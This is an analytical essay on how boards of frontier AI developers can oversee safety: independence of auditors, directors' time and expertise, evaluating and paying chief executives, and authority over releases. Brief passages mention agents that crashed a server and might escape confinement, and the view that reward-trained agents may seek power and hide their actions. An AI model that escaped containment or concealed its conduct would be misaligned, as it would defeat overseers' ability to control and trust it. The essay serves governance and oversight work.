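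NPR found many researchers who agreed with that criticism. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees. None could read the company's Slack, where staff discuss their work. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI approves in advance which employees the assessors may talk to freely. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before continuing the conversation.

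Such a rule might protect trade secrets, but employees could not complain about management without management knowing. Few may volunteer after OpenAI dismissed two safety researchers who say their contact with outside organisations was part of the reason. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

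Outside investigators can also have too little time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that those who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent only six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, which gives the magazine a reason to be unfriendly, but the investigators themselves admitted these limits.

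OpenAI's directors have more to gain than the public from Transluce's part of the company's embedded assessment pilot. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that OpenAI can request the removal of confidential material from the published report, which may not discuss AI models that only OpenAI's staff can use. But the Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take a dispute directly to the committee. An evaluator who can reach directors without the chief executive's permission is very useful to them, and a board could include that right in every such contract.

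The committee will read mostly about AI models and the tests for them. None of the four assessors' announced tasks includes finding out who approved a restart or whether executives followed the safety framework. Outside evaluators can supply much of a model audit and part of a system audit, but the board would still need someone to audit how management makes decisions.

### Who pays the auditor

A company usually chooses its auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to hire the same firm again. An auditor who wants the next contract has a reason to accept a narrow task or soften a conclusion. Financial auditors face the same temptation, but they work to agreed accounting standards, and in the United States a listed company's audit committee must hire and oversee them.

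Safety auditors lack comparable standards. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) objects that the White House accord leaves open who may act as an assessor, what counts as independence and how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could both keep their promise even if one had a thorough audit and the other a superficial one. She also warns that customers may mistake a good result on a few controls for approval of the whole system.

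Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, and would profit if developers had to buy more of it. But National Law Review supports her description of the gap, also noting that the accord names no auditors and sets no detailed standards for testing. Her remedies deserve more suspicion. Accreditation could help a board exclude incompetent firms, but a strict requirement might favour established assurance companies over research groups such as METR, which know far more about how AI models misbehave. Desai accepts that audits need expertise in both assurance and AI.

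Transluce is taking no money from OpenAI for the pilot, apart from computing costs, equipment and desk space, but it still depends on OpenAI for access. It also hopes to return in early 2027 for a broader assessment, though the two have yet to settle the details. An evaluator that expects to need a company's goodwill might hesitate to offend it, even without a fee. Transluce is partly protected from this pressure because it can publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused.

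A board committee can reduce the auditor's conflict of interest without waiting for new laws. It can choose the auditor itself, agree the scope and the fee, forbid the firm to sell consultancy to management, and require the firm to send it the full report at the same time as management gets it. If management disputes a finding, the committee has to decide who is right, so at least one member must understand the argument well enough to judge it.

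## Directors' time, technical knowledge and staff

Most directors have little time to settle a technical dispute between an auditor and management, and few have the knowledge.

### How many hours a safety decision can get

*2025 Inside the Public Company Boardroom* (Sikora, 2025) reports that independent directors of American companies now spend more than 300 hours a year on the role, up from under 250 a decade ago. *Time Commitment*, by the search firm Egon Zehnder, gives a range of 20 to 40 days, or 160 to 320 hours at eight hours a day.

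Other figures are lower or less certain. In Spencer Stuart's *Director Pulse Survey*, directors of public companies averaged 321 hours and directors of private companies 150, but only 95 people supplied these figures. The 2024 edition gives 242 and 148. Most respondents in 2024 said their hours had gone up, so the lower public-company average probably reflects a different group of directors. The hours include some travel.

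A developer releases three or four major AI models a year, at the pace Gomez and colleagues cite. It usually publishes a system card for each one, which reports what the model can do, how it might cause harm and which safeguards it has. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, published in May 2025, was about 120 pages long. At three minutes a page, a director would need six hours to read it once.

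Suppose that ten safety decisions a year reach the directors, including releases, restarts after an incident and the budget for safeguards, and that directors spend a tenth of their hours on safety. Suppose also that members of the safety committee spend another six hours a month on it. Six hours is realistic, since 43% of public-company directors in Spencer Stuart's undated survey spent at least that much time a month on audit committee work.

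| Director | Hours a year on safety | Time per decision, if there are 10 | Time per decision, if there are 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private company, 150 hours a year in total | 15 | 1.5 hours | 20 minutes |
| Public company, 300 hours a year in total | 30 | 3 hours | 45 minutes |
| Public company, with safety committee work on top | 102 | 10 hours | 2.5 hours |

An ordinary director of a public company would therefore have half the time needed to read the system card. A committee member could read it and have about four hours left for questions. The tenth of a director's hours assumed for safety is a guess, but even a fifth would give an ordinary director only just enough time to read the card.

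These averages also don't account for when directors have to do the work. A director with a full-time job may not have ten hours free in the week when a model is ready for release. Management can help by sending a draft of the system card early. Otherwise directors will have to rely on a summary, which management usually writes.

### Directors who sit on many boards

Directors with too many commitments seem slower to dismiss a chief executive who performs badly. Fich and Shivdasani (2006), in *Are Busy Boards Effective Monitors?*, followed 508 large American industrial companies from 1989 to 1995. They classed about a fifth of the boards as busy, meaning that at least half of the outside directors (those with no other ties to the company) sat on three or more boards.

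One study estimated how much more likely a chief executive was to lose the job after a 50% decline in the company's return on assets (profit relative to what the company owns), compared with its industry. The probability rose by 6.9 percentage points if the board was independent and not busy, but by 1.5 points if it was independent and busy, which was too little to distinguish from no change.

The estimate depends on only 58 forced departures, so a few unusual cases could have affected it. The definition of "busy" also matters. When Fich and Shivdasani instead used the average number of seats per director, they, like earlier researchers, found no clear link with the company's market value.

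It is also hard to tell whether busy directors cause poor oversight. A struggling company might, for example, recruit well-connected directors to rescue it. Fich and Shivdasani found that poor performance did not make a company more likely to appoint busy directors. They also found that busy directors were more likely to leave after poor results, which should have made busy boards look better than they were.

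*Busy Directors and Firm Performance* (Hauser, 2018) separates the effect of a director's workload from the effect of their ability. When one company buys another, most directors of the acquired company lose their seats. Hauser looked at the other companies where these people were still directors. The directors' skills were the same, but they now had more time.

When directors lost one seat on another board, return on assets at the companies they still served rose by about 0.3%, or nearly $6 million a year in operating income for a typical company. The gains were larger when the lost seat had required more travel, which suggests that the extra time caused them. The directors also became more likely to join or chair committees. Daniliuc, Li and Wee (2021), in *Busy directors and firm performance*, confirmed the main result with a larger sample.

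However, Field, Lowry and Mkrtchyan found in *Are busy boards detrimental?* that busy boards are common at newly listed companies and add to their value, probably because the directors' experience and contacts make them good advisers. The benefits were smallest at the largest established companies, which need more monitoring than advice. Anthropic is newly listed but also one of the world's most valuable companies, so it is unclear which group it resembles.

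For safety oversight, monitoring matters more than advice on strategy. Research summarised in *Are Directors Holding Multiple Board Seats Too Busy or Well-Connected?* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog found that connections between boards helped directors give advice, while their monitoring of financial reports depended mostly on how busy they were. When directors who were also chief executives or finance chiefs lost a board seat, the companies whose boards they still sat on improved less than those of other directors, perhaps because they spent the extra time on their main job. This is a reason for concern about Vélez and Vince at OpenAI and Narasimhan at Anthropic, who each run a large company.

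Even directors with few board seats can become distracted. Masulis and Zhang (2018) estimate that outside events seriously distract about 20% of independent directors in a typical year, and that these directors attend fewer meetings. If the distractions are unrelated, the chance that at least one member of a four-person committee is distracted would be about 59%. A small safety committee therefore shouldn't depend on one person to understand the evidence.

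These researchers studied profits, market values, financial reports and dismissals, but not safety. Directors can follow those more easily than the risks of an AI model. A shortage of time could do more damage where warning signs are harder to find, but nobody has tested this at AI developers.

### What happened at banks with expert directors

Banks offer the closest large body of evidence on directors' technical knowledge because, like AI developers, they can take risks that look profitable until they cause a disaster. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) studied 72 American bank holding companies between 1995 and 2010. Counting each company once a year, they found that in 69% of cases no independent director on the committee overseeing risk had worked in finance.

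Appointing more financial experts to a bank's board may not reduce the risks the bank takes. Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014), in *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, found that American banks with more financial expertise among their independent directors took more risk before the 2007–2008 financial crisis. These banks performed clearly worse during the crisis, and there was weak evidence that they had performed slightly better before it.

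Minton and colleagues think the experts supported more risk because it looked good for shareholders at the time. They found that their results were not explained by powerful chief executives choosing experts who would approve whatever they wanted. Another possibility is that banks planning to take complicated risks recruited directors who understood them, in which case the experts did not cause the risk-taking.

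Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck (2015), in *Impact of Supervisory Board Members' Professional Background on Banks' Risk-Taking*, found a similar pattern at 200 regional cooperative banks in Germany from 2004 to 2009. Banks with more financial expertise on the supervisory board, which oversees management, took more risk and performed no better. Cooperative banks belong to their members, so pressure from stock-market investors is unlikely to explain the result. The researchers suspect that entrepreneurs on these boards were overconfident.

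Ellul and Yerramilli found a more encouraging pattern when they looked at how banks organised their risk management. They built an index from six facts about each company:

- whether it had a chief risk officer
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether they were among the five best-paid executives
- how their pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether an independent director on the risk committee had worked in finance
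- whether the committee met more often than average.

Companies that scored higher on the index before the crisis had fewer bad loans and better returns during it. They also had lower tail risk, which Ellul and Yerramilli measured as a company's average share-price loss on its worst 5% of trading days. These companies may simply have been more cautious, which could explain both their strong risk management and their smaller losses. Ellul and Yerramilli compared each company with itself over time, ran further statistical tests, and concluded that changes in a company's appetite for risk could not explain the whole pattern. They acknowledge, however, that cause and effect are very difficult to separate here.

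The index also combines the risk officer's standing with the committee's experience and activity, so it cannot show which mattered most. Companies with more financial experts across the whole board tended to score lower on it, perhaps because they thought they needed a strong risk officer less. A developer could make the same mistake by appointing a famous AI researcher as a director and then neglecting its safety staff.

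Losses do not always prompt a company to improve its risk management. Companies with high tail risk during Russia's 1998 financial crisis had weaker risk management than others over the next decade, and they strengthened it no more than the others did. Directors of an AI developer should therefore not assume that, after a serious incident, management will fix the underlying problem without pressure from the board.

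Knowing how to make money from complex securities did not make bank directors more careful with them. Similarly, someone who has spent a career building AI models may understand them well but share the chief executive's confidence in them. A safety committee needs people who know how AI models fail and see it as their job to look for failures.

### Who understands AI on developers' boards

The usual way of choosing directors is unlikely to produce people with technical knowledge. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2025 U.S. Board Index* (2025) describes that year's new directors at large American companies as older and more likely to have been chief executives or financial executives. Sikora notes that the share of directors whose biographies mention technology skills has risen by only a few percentage points in recent years.

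#### OpenAI

OpenAI has the most technical knowledge on its safety committee. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University whose research includes ways of getting AI models to ignore their safeguards, so he should be able to recognise a weak safety test. The committee was not independent at first, because Altman was a member from its creation in May 2024 until that September, when Kolter became chair.

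The other members at that time were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, a lawyer and former Sony executive. Nakasone is not an AI researcher, but his experience is relevant to AI agents that break into computer networks.

Paul Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and the committee in September 2026. He once led research at OpenAI on making language models behave as people intend, and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit where METR began as a team. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he says he became a director because of the risk that rapid progress in AI will lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control. He estimates that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and stresses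 that these figures express his own beliefs and do not come from a precise model.

Christiano worries that AI systems could soon automate AI research and improve very quickly. He also thinks training agents to maximise reward can lead them to seek power and hide what they have done. He does not believe the industry, including OpenAI, is on course to reduce the danger to an acceptable level, but he thinks OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it acts well. He says his appointment is neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

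The bank directors that Minton and colleagues studied seem to have supported more risk, whereas Christiano joined because he thinks the risk is too high. Expertise helps directors judge a risk, but how much risk they will accept depends on their values and on whose interests they serve. But Christiano has only one vote, and he did not say in his statement how much time he will have for the committee.

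AI safety is a small field, and its experts often have ties to developers or to the organisations that evaluate them. Christiano used to work for OpenAI. METR, which grew out of the organisation he founded, is now assessing the company. Kolter co-founded Gray Swan, which tests the security of AI models. Such ties can help a director understand a report, but may make it harder to question a former colleague's work. The board should disclose these ties and ask someone else to lead on any matter where they create a conflict of interest.

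#### Anthropic, Alphabet and Meta

The Anthropic director with the most obvious expertise in AI is Dario Amodei, the chief executive whom the board has to judge. He led research at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic. None of the directors who did not work for Anthropic in early October 2026 had made a career in AI research, though Hastings has a master's degree in computer science. If Amodei gave these directors a technical reason for releasing a model, they would need someone else to tell them whether it was sound.

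Some trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust have a background in AI safety, but they do not vote on the company's decisions. A board seat was still empty in early October, and the trustees could have filled it with someone able to challenge Amodei on technical questions.

Alphabet's board has considerable scientific knowledge. Its 2025 proxy statement listed John Hennessy, a computer scientist known for his work on processor design, as chair, and Frances Arnold, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, as a director. Larry Page and Sergey Brin also trained as computer scientists. Meta's directors in 2025 included Hock Tan, who runs the chipmaker Broadcom, and several people who had built technology companies, such as Drew Houston of Dropbox. These directors could follow much of a technical briefing, but none was known mainly for research on AI safety.

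Neither Alphabet nor Meta listed a board committee devoted to AI safety in its 2025 proxy statement. Under the White House accord, both have promised an independent committee to oversee their controls. If they fill it with existing directors, they will probably need to bring in outside expertise.

### Expert directors or expert staff

Karnofsky thinks nonprofits should not usually choose directors for narrow expertise, because they can hire experts as advisers. He makes an exception when the board needs an independent view of a technical subject to judge the chief executive. Otherwise, he prefers a director who cares about the mission and will challenge the chief executive when necessary.

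OpenAI resumed testing on July 7 after its agents had crashed a server. Any director could ask who approved the restart and whether anyone could explain the crash. The board could hire a security specialist to find out whether the repair would stop the agents from escaping. But if the specialist said that some risk remained, and management argued that the tests were important enough to justify it, the directors, not the specialist, would have to decide whether management's judgement was reasonable.

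At a frontier developer, Karnofsky's exception therefore covers much of the safety committee's work. The chief executive's most important decisions often depend on disputed technical evidence. A director who cannot follow the dispute has to judge the chief executive by confidence, reputation or results, and results may come too late. Karnofsky's advice still makes sense for the rest of the board, where willingness to vote against the chief executive is probably more valuable than additional expertise in computer science.

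An expert director has several advantages over an adviser. The director has a vote, takes part in closed sessions and can notice an evasive answer while the chief executive is still in the room. Delaware law also gives each director a right to inspect company records for purposes related to the role, whereas an adviser sees only what the board or management arranges. An expert director can also help choose advisers, which is difficult for people who do not know the field.

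Having a single technical expert on a committee can make the other directors less careful. They may assume the expert has read everything, and approve a release because the expert raised no objection. If the expert is mistaken or absent, the committee is no better informed than it would be without one. Two experts willing to disagree in front of the other directors would be safer, because the others could hear what the disagreement was about.

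Even expert directors cannot supply enough hours. Two full-time employees, each working 1,800 hours a year, would give the committee 3,600 hours, about 35 times what one committee member has in the earlier example. They could read test logs, compare a draft system card with the underlying results and write a short paper on what management had left out. They could also keep track of promised repairs when directors leave. Their salaries would be tiny compared with a frontier developer's spending on training models.

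The committee would have to control these employees' appointment, pay and dismissal, as with the heads of safety and internal audit. They would also need direct access to records and engineers, because otherwise they could only summarise management's reports, which are themselves summaries.

Part-time advisers cost less and can help with questions that need specialised knowledge, such as those about biological weapons. When OpenAI set up its safety committee in 2024, it said the company would retain outside experts, including Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the National Security Agency, and John Carlin, a former Justice Department official. If management chooses and pays such advisers, they have the same conflict of interest as an auditor, so the committee should have its own budget for them.

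## Annual evaluation and pay of the chief executive

A safety committee with its own staff can collect evidence about the chief executive all year, but the full board also needs a scheduled time to weigh it. Otherwise directors tend to ask whether they have the right person only after something has gone wrong, when the question sounds like an accusation. Karnofsky recommends a regular review and notes that many nonprofits seem to have no formal process for this.

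The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have a committee of independent directors approve the chief executive's goals and judge performance against them, but it lets the committee choose the goals. Larcker, Miles and Tayan surveyed 160 chief executives and directors of North American companies in 2013. Most believed that their evaluations balanced financial and other results, but boards gave by far the most weight to financial and operating figures and the share price. Customer service, innovation and staff development counted for much less. The survey is old and fairly small, but boards of AI developers could easily neglect safety in the same way, since no quarterly figure measures it.

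### How a full evaluation would run

Before each year starts, the board and the chief executive agree in writing on a handful of goals for the evaluation. Directors can check at the end of the year whether the chief executive met a specific goal, such as "Restart no test after an unexplained failure without a review," whereas "Maintain a strong safety culture" is too vague to be much use.

The board should also record which decisions belong to the chief executive personally. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that at OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision on whether a model is safe enough to release. Altman therefore cannot easily tell the board that a bad release was someone else's choice. Anthropic's prospectus is less clear. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas,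 told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement that management defer to the board on such questions.

During the year, the committee's staff keep a file of audit findings, incident reports, outside evaluators' results and management's promises to the board. The chief executive writes a self-assessment, and the staff compare it with the file.

In the format Karnofsky has seen most often, one director interviews the chief executive's direct reports and perhaps some others. The director combines their answers with information about the organisation's progress and reports on what the chief executive does well and could do better. The organisation often supplies that information, so the chief executive's own staff may influence the review. The interviewer also often lacks key facts, and staff hold back, but Karnofsky still finds the exercise useful.

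Asking about events instead of opinions would reduce both problems. A senior executive may not want to call the chief executive dishonest, but could say whether anyone had told them that a model could skip a review. Mira Murati testified in 2026 that Altman once wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a model to bypass the internal safety board (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). A director who heard this in an interview could have checked it by asking the lawyers. Interviewers should also speak to people below the chief executive's direct reports, such as those who run tests for dangerous capabilities, because if they interview only the eight or ten direct reports, the chief executive can soon tell who made a distinctive complaint.

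In the earlier example, an ordinary public-company director could give 30 hours a year to safety. Ten one-hour interviews, plus an hour each for notes and checking, would take 20 of those hours. The committee's staff could do much of the preparation, but a director should ask the questions.

The board discusses the evidence in a closed session. Each director can write down a judgement on every goal beforehand, so that the first speaker does not sway the others. The written findings should include the evidence for each judgement and what the board expects next. The chief executive can correct errors and attach a reply, and the board keeps the document for directors who join later.

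Finally, the board decides how to respond to the evaluation. It might change the chief executive's pay, take back some delegated decisions, or declare Hoffman's yellow light and set a date for ending it. At the extreme, it starts looking for a successor. Outsiders will seldom learn which it chose. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to know how well a company is governed because it has to disclose so little.

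### Why results are a poor guide when disasters are rare

A board cannot judge a chief executive's care over catastrophic risk by results, as it can judge a sales director by sales, because most careless leaders will not have caused a catastrophe.

Suppose a careful chief executive runs a 1% risk of disaster each year and a careless one runs a 4% risk, and the directors think theirs is equally likely to be either. The probability of ten years without a disaster is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, under the careful chief executive and 0.96¹⁰, or about 66%, under the careless one. Ten such years are therefore only 1.36 times as likely under the careful one, which raises the probability that the board has a careful chief executive from 50% to 58%. The directors would need 72 years without a disaster for that probability to reach 90%.

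The board learns more from a disaster, but it learns too late and can still draw the wrong conclusion. A disaster is four times as likely in any year under the careless chief executive as under the careful one, so after a disaster the probability that the chief executive is careless rises to 80%. A board that dismissed the chief executive for the disaster alone would be dismissing a careful one in one case out of five.

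Conduct is much easier to learn from. Suppose a careless leader skips a required safety review in 30% of releases and a careful one in 2%. A single skipped review is then evidence that the leader is careless, because it is 15 times as likely under a careless leader as under a careful one.

| What the board observes | Chance that the leader is careful, starting from 50% |
|---|---|
| One year without a disaster | 51% |
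| Ten years without a disaster | 58% |
| A disaster | 20% |
| One release, reviewed | 58% |
| Four releases, all reviewed | 79% |
| Four releases, one of them not reviewed | 15% |
| One release, not reviewed | 6% |

A board learns about as much from one completed review as from ten years without a disaster. After one skipped review, even directors who were initially 90% sure that their chief executive was careful should think they were more likely wrong than right.

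The rates are invented, and real evidence would be messier. An engineer may have skipped a review without the chief executive's knowledge, or an urgent security repair may have justified it. The calculation also assumes that the board sees every skipped review. If the careless leader hides nine out of ten and the careful one hides none, the board is only 1.5 times as likely to see a skipped review under the careless leader, and four apparently clean releases raise the probability that the leader is careful from 50% to just 51%. The board would then learn very little from watching conduct, so someone outside the chief executive's control has to count the skipped reviews.

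A good measure should come up several times a year, distinguish careful leaders from careless ones, and leave records that someone independent can check. The following measures meet these criteria reasonably well.

| Measure | Who can check it | How management could improve the figure without improving safety |
|---|---|---|
| Share of releases and restarts that had the required review beforehand | Internal audit | Classify more of them as too minor to need one |
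| Days between a reportable incident and the board hearing of it | Committee staff, using system logs | Record the discovery late |
| Promised repairs that are past their deadline | Internal audit | Mark them as finished without a new test |
| Decisions taken against the safety staff's advice, and the reasons given | Head of safety, in private | Press staff to soften the advice first |
| Statements to the board that proved false or incomplete | Committee staff, using board papers | Tell the board less |
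| Money and computing power that safeguards received, compared with what management promised | Committee staff, using the accounts | Relabel product work as safety work |

The last measure could have been applied at OpenAI, which promised in July 2023 to give a new team working on the control of highly capable AI 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Fortune reported in 2024, citing unnamed people, that the team never received anything close to that amount. A director could have asked how much the team had received without needing to understand its research.

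Directors should use these figures to decide what to ask. A chief executive who overruled the safety staff four times may have been right each time, and a count of zero may mean that staff are afraid to object.

### A skipped review that did no harm

If a chief executive skips a required review and the model turns out to be safe, the board could treat this as a breach or as a technicality. David Schizer, Musk's expert on nonprofit governance, took the stricter view when he testified in May 2026.

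Musk's lawyer alleged that Altman skipped GPT-4 Turbo's review and misled others about it. Schizer said that a board could not accept such conduct, even if the model proved safe. The Mendocino Voice reports that he based this on safety being a core part of OpenAI's mission. He considered a failure to give the board complete and reliable information equally unacceptable, and said that a board may dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* quotes him as saying "What matters is the process issue," by which he meant that if a rule requires a safety review, the review has to happen.

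OpenAI's lawyer, Randall Jackson, argued that Schizer was not qualified to judge the company because he knew nothing about AI technology and could not value OpenAI's intellectual property. Schizer answered that he did not need to understand AI to assess what a nonprofit's board has to do.

In his main argument, Jackson pointed out that the nonprofit's stake in the business was worth an estimated $200 billion and asked whether a lack of funds kept OpenAI from pursuing any part of its mission. Schizer replied that it could have had more money if the board had done its job. This exchange is relevant to Schizer's criticism of OpenAI's deals with Microsoft, but not to his view of skipped reviews.

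There are reasons to be cautious about Schizer's testimony. Musk's side paid him $1,500 an hour, and he estimated his earnings so far at between $300,000 and $375,000. He had never testified as an expert, though he had run a nonprofit with more than a thousand employees. He described what nonprofits customarily do, which is not a legal standard for AI safety. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had told the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," according to AP's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026).

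Schizer seems right on the narrow point, though. In the example above, a skipped review counts against the chief executive by about 15 to 1 whether or not the model later causes harm. The chief executive also did not know the outcome at the time. If the board excuses every skipped review that ends well, it will excuse nearly all of them, because most models would have passed.

Jackson's objection about expertise applies more strongly when the rule is being written. Somebody with technical knowledge has to decide which changes to a model are large enough to require a review, and honest people can disagree about an update to an existing model. Once the rule exists, any director can check whether management followed it. Strict enforcement gives management a reason to narrow the rule or rush the reviews, so the safety committee should approve any change to the rule, and auditors should check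 the quality of some reviews as well as their dates.

### What developers pay their chief executives for

A board can also tie the chief executive's pay to its findings. The reported pay of the people who run leading AI developers rewards them mainly for staying and for making the company more valuable.

Dario Amodei received $17.96 million from Anthropic in 2025. According to Financial Express, this included about $650,000 in salary, $9.26 million in restricted stock units, which turn into shares if he meets certain conditions, and $4.03 million in share options. Anthropic says it pays its executives mostly in equity to retain them and to align their incentives with long-term shareholder value, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO's $18 Million Pay Was Mostly Stock And Options*. Shareholder value is only one of the three interests that the directors of a public benefit corporation must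 balance. Awards made in 2026 depend on continued service and on Anthropic's registration for the stock-market listing having taken effect, which is the one performance condition, and none of the reported conditions concerns safety.

Anthropic's board is well placed to consider safety when it sets the chief executive's pay. Vas Narasimhan chairs the compensation committee, according to Financial Express, and is one of two members of the safety and risk committee, according to KSL.com's *Who controls powerful AI?* He could bring the safety committee's findings to the compensation committee, if he has time while running Novartis.

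But a bonus might not influence Amodei much. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* calculates that each founder planned to sell about $250 million of shares in the listing, at an assumed price of $74. Amodei's entire pay for 2025 was about 7% of that sum. The founders have also made non-binding pledges to give away 80% of their shares, which suggests that making more money is not their main goal.

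Larger share awards would give the board more leverage if they carried safety conditions. At the end of 2025, Amodei held 1,717,000 unvested stock units, which he could still lose. They were worth about $30 million then, and would be worth about $143 million at the listing price of $83. However, NDTV Profit reports that severance agreements from October 2026 promise the founders up to two years' salary and faster vesting of some awards if they leave in specified circumstances. A board that negotiates such an agreement should deny these benefits to a chief executive who conceals a safety incident.

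Boards at other developers have even less pay to withhold. SpaceX paid Musk $54,080 in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei made US$18 million in 2025*. The company has also promised him shares with extra votes if its market value reaches $7.5 trillion and it puts a million people on Mars. Zuckerberg takes a $1 salary at Meta and has a fortune in its shares. Altman received no shares in OpenAI's restructuring, though Tech Brew reports that he acknowledged at the trial that he had an indirect stake through the startup investor Y Combinator. Pichai, a hired manager, is the exception. Alphabet reported only $10.9 million of pay for him in 2025, most of it for personal security, but a measure that includes changes in the value of his unvested shares came to $213.9 million. Alphabet's board could make future awards depend partly on safety, and the money at stake would probably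 matter to him.

The closest precedent is at Microsoft, though it concerns cybersecurity rather than AI safety. In April 2024, a US government review board severely criticised the company over a breach by Chinese hackers. Microsoft then announced that part of its senior leaders' pay would depend on progress in security. From the following financial year, security was to determine a third of the individual-performance part of each leader's annual bonus. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, also asked the board to reduce his cash bonus for the year that had just ended, and received $5.2 million instead of about $10.7 million. His total pay still rose by 63% to $79 million because his share awards had grown, and was about 6% lower than it would have been without the reduction. The reduction showed staff that the board held him responsible, but the money itself is unlikely to have changed his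 priorities.

### How safety bonuses can hide danger

Oil companies have linked pay to safety for much longer, with discouraging results. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people, nine of them employees of Transocean, which owned the rig. Transocean still told shareholders that 2010 had been its best year for safety, as measured by the rate and potential severity of recorded incidents. Its executives received part of their bonuses based on these figures. After a public outcry, the most senior executives gave that part to a fund for the victims' families.

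Transocean's measure mostly captured common accidents, such as falls and crushed fingers, which have little to do with whether a well explodes. After an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005, an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, found that BP had wrongly taken falling injury rates as a sign that it was controlling the danger of fires and explosions. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it paid its chief executive for reducing the number of offensive chatbot answers and assumed that its agents were therefore well confined.

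Bonuses can also discourage people from reporting incidents. When the US Government Accountability Office examined workplace safety incentives in 2012, it found little research, but several experts told it that rewarding low injury counts can lead workers not to report injuries. These schemes mostly covered ordinary workers, and a chief executive has more ways to influence a count, including deciding what qualifies as an incident and who investigates it. If California's allegations are correct, OpenAI publicly reported only about a third of the incidents it disclosed to investigators, and a bonus for a low public count would have rewarded the smaller number.

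Aviation offers a better model for reporting. American pilots can confidentially report their mistakes to a system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. A developer could similarly rule out pay cuts for incidents that management reports on time, and penalise only late reports and concealment. Boeing tied 60% of the annual bonus in its commercial aircraft division to safety and quality measures after a panel blew off one of its aircraft in January 2024. It is too early to tell whether this has made the aircraft safer, and much depends on whether the measures reward finding defects or having none on record.

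Some boards hold back part of a bonus for several years in case a problem emerges. This does little to separate careful leaders from careless ones if the bonus is lost only when a disaster occurs. With the yearly risks used earlier, the careful leader would receive a bonus held back for five years 95% of the time, and the careless one 82% of the time. Holding back the bonus is more useful if the board can cancel it on finding that the chief executive hid a failed test or misled the directors, since such discoveries often take years.

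A founder who is already wealthy may care more about losing authority than losing money. After a poor evaluation, the board could require the safety committee to approve every restart and major release for the next six months. It could return these decisions to the chief executive once auditors confirm that the required reviews are taking place.

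## Board decisions on releasing, pausing and training models

Before a board can take a safety decision back from the chief executive, it has to know who makes that decision now. Frontier developers explain this, with varying clarity, in their safety frameworks, which are published rules for the safeguards a model needs based on its capabilities.

### Who decides under each safety framework

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends which safeguards a model needs. Senior management can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision, according to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. The April 2025 version of the framework, described here, was still in force during the incidents of summer 2026.

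The table gives the rules, as of 2025, in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, and the others may have revised theirs.

| Developer | Who decides on a release | Who advises | What directors hear or can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Chief executive or a delegate | Safety Advisory Group | The committee hears about major releases beforehand and can halt them |
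| Anthropic | Chief executive and the responsible scaling officer | Internal and outside experts | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the decision and the evidence before the release goes ahead |
| Google DeepMind | Internal councils of senior staff | Not specified | No stated role for Alphabet's board |
| Meta | Senior managers | Internal and, where appropriate, outside experts | No stated role |
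| xAI | Not specified, though employees are responsible for particular risks | Not specified | No stated role |

Only OpenAI's directors have an express power to stop a particular release. That power comes from the company's agreements with two attorneys general, and Not For Private Gain points out that it is not in the framework itself.

The other boards can still use whatever general power they have to overrule management, but a director who wanted to do so would have to hear about the release, get a meeting called and win a vote before launch. Anthropic's directors should at least have the evidence by then, but the 2025 policy seems to have set no minimum reading time, so a report delivered the night before would have met the requirement.

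California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they review their risk assessments when deciding to release a model or use it extensively inside the company, but lets them choose who makes the decision.

### How the powers of OpenAI's board changed

OpenAI adopted the first version of its Preparedness Framework on December 18, 2023, according to the entry *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in AGORA, a database of AI policies. Altman had returned as chief executive less than a month earlier. Under the framework, staff rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical. The company could release a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or lower, and develop it further only if that risk was high or lower. MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023) reports that the board could veto management's decisions.

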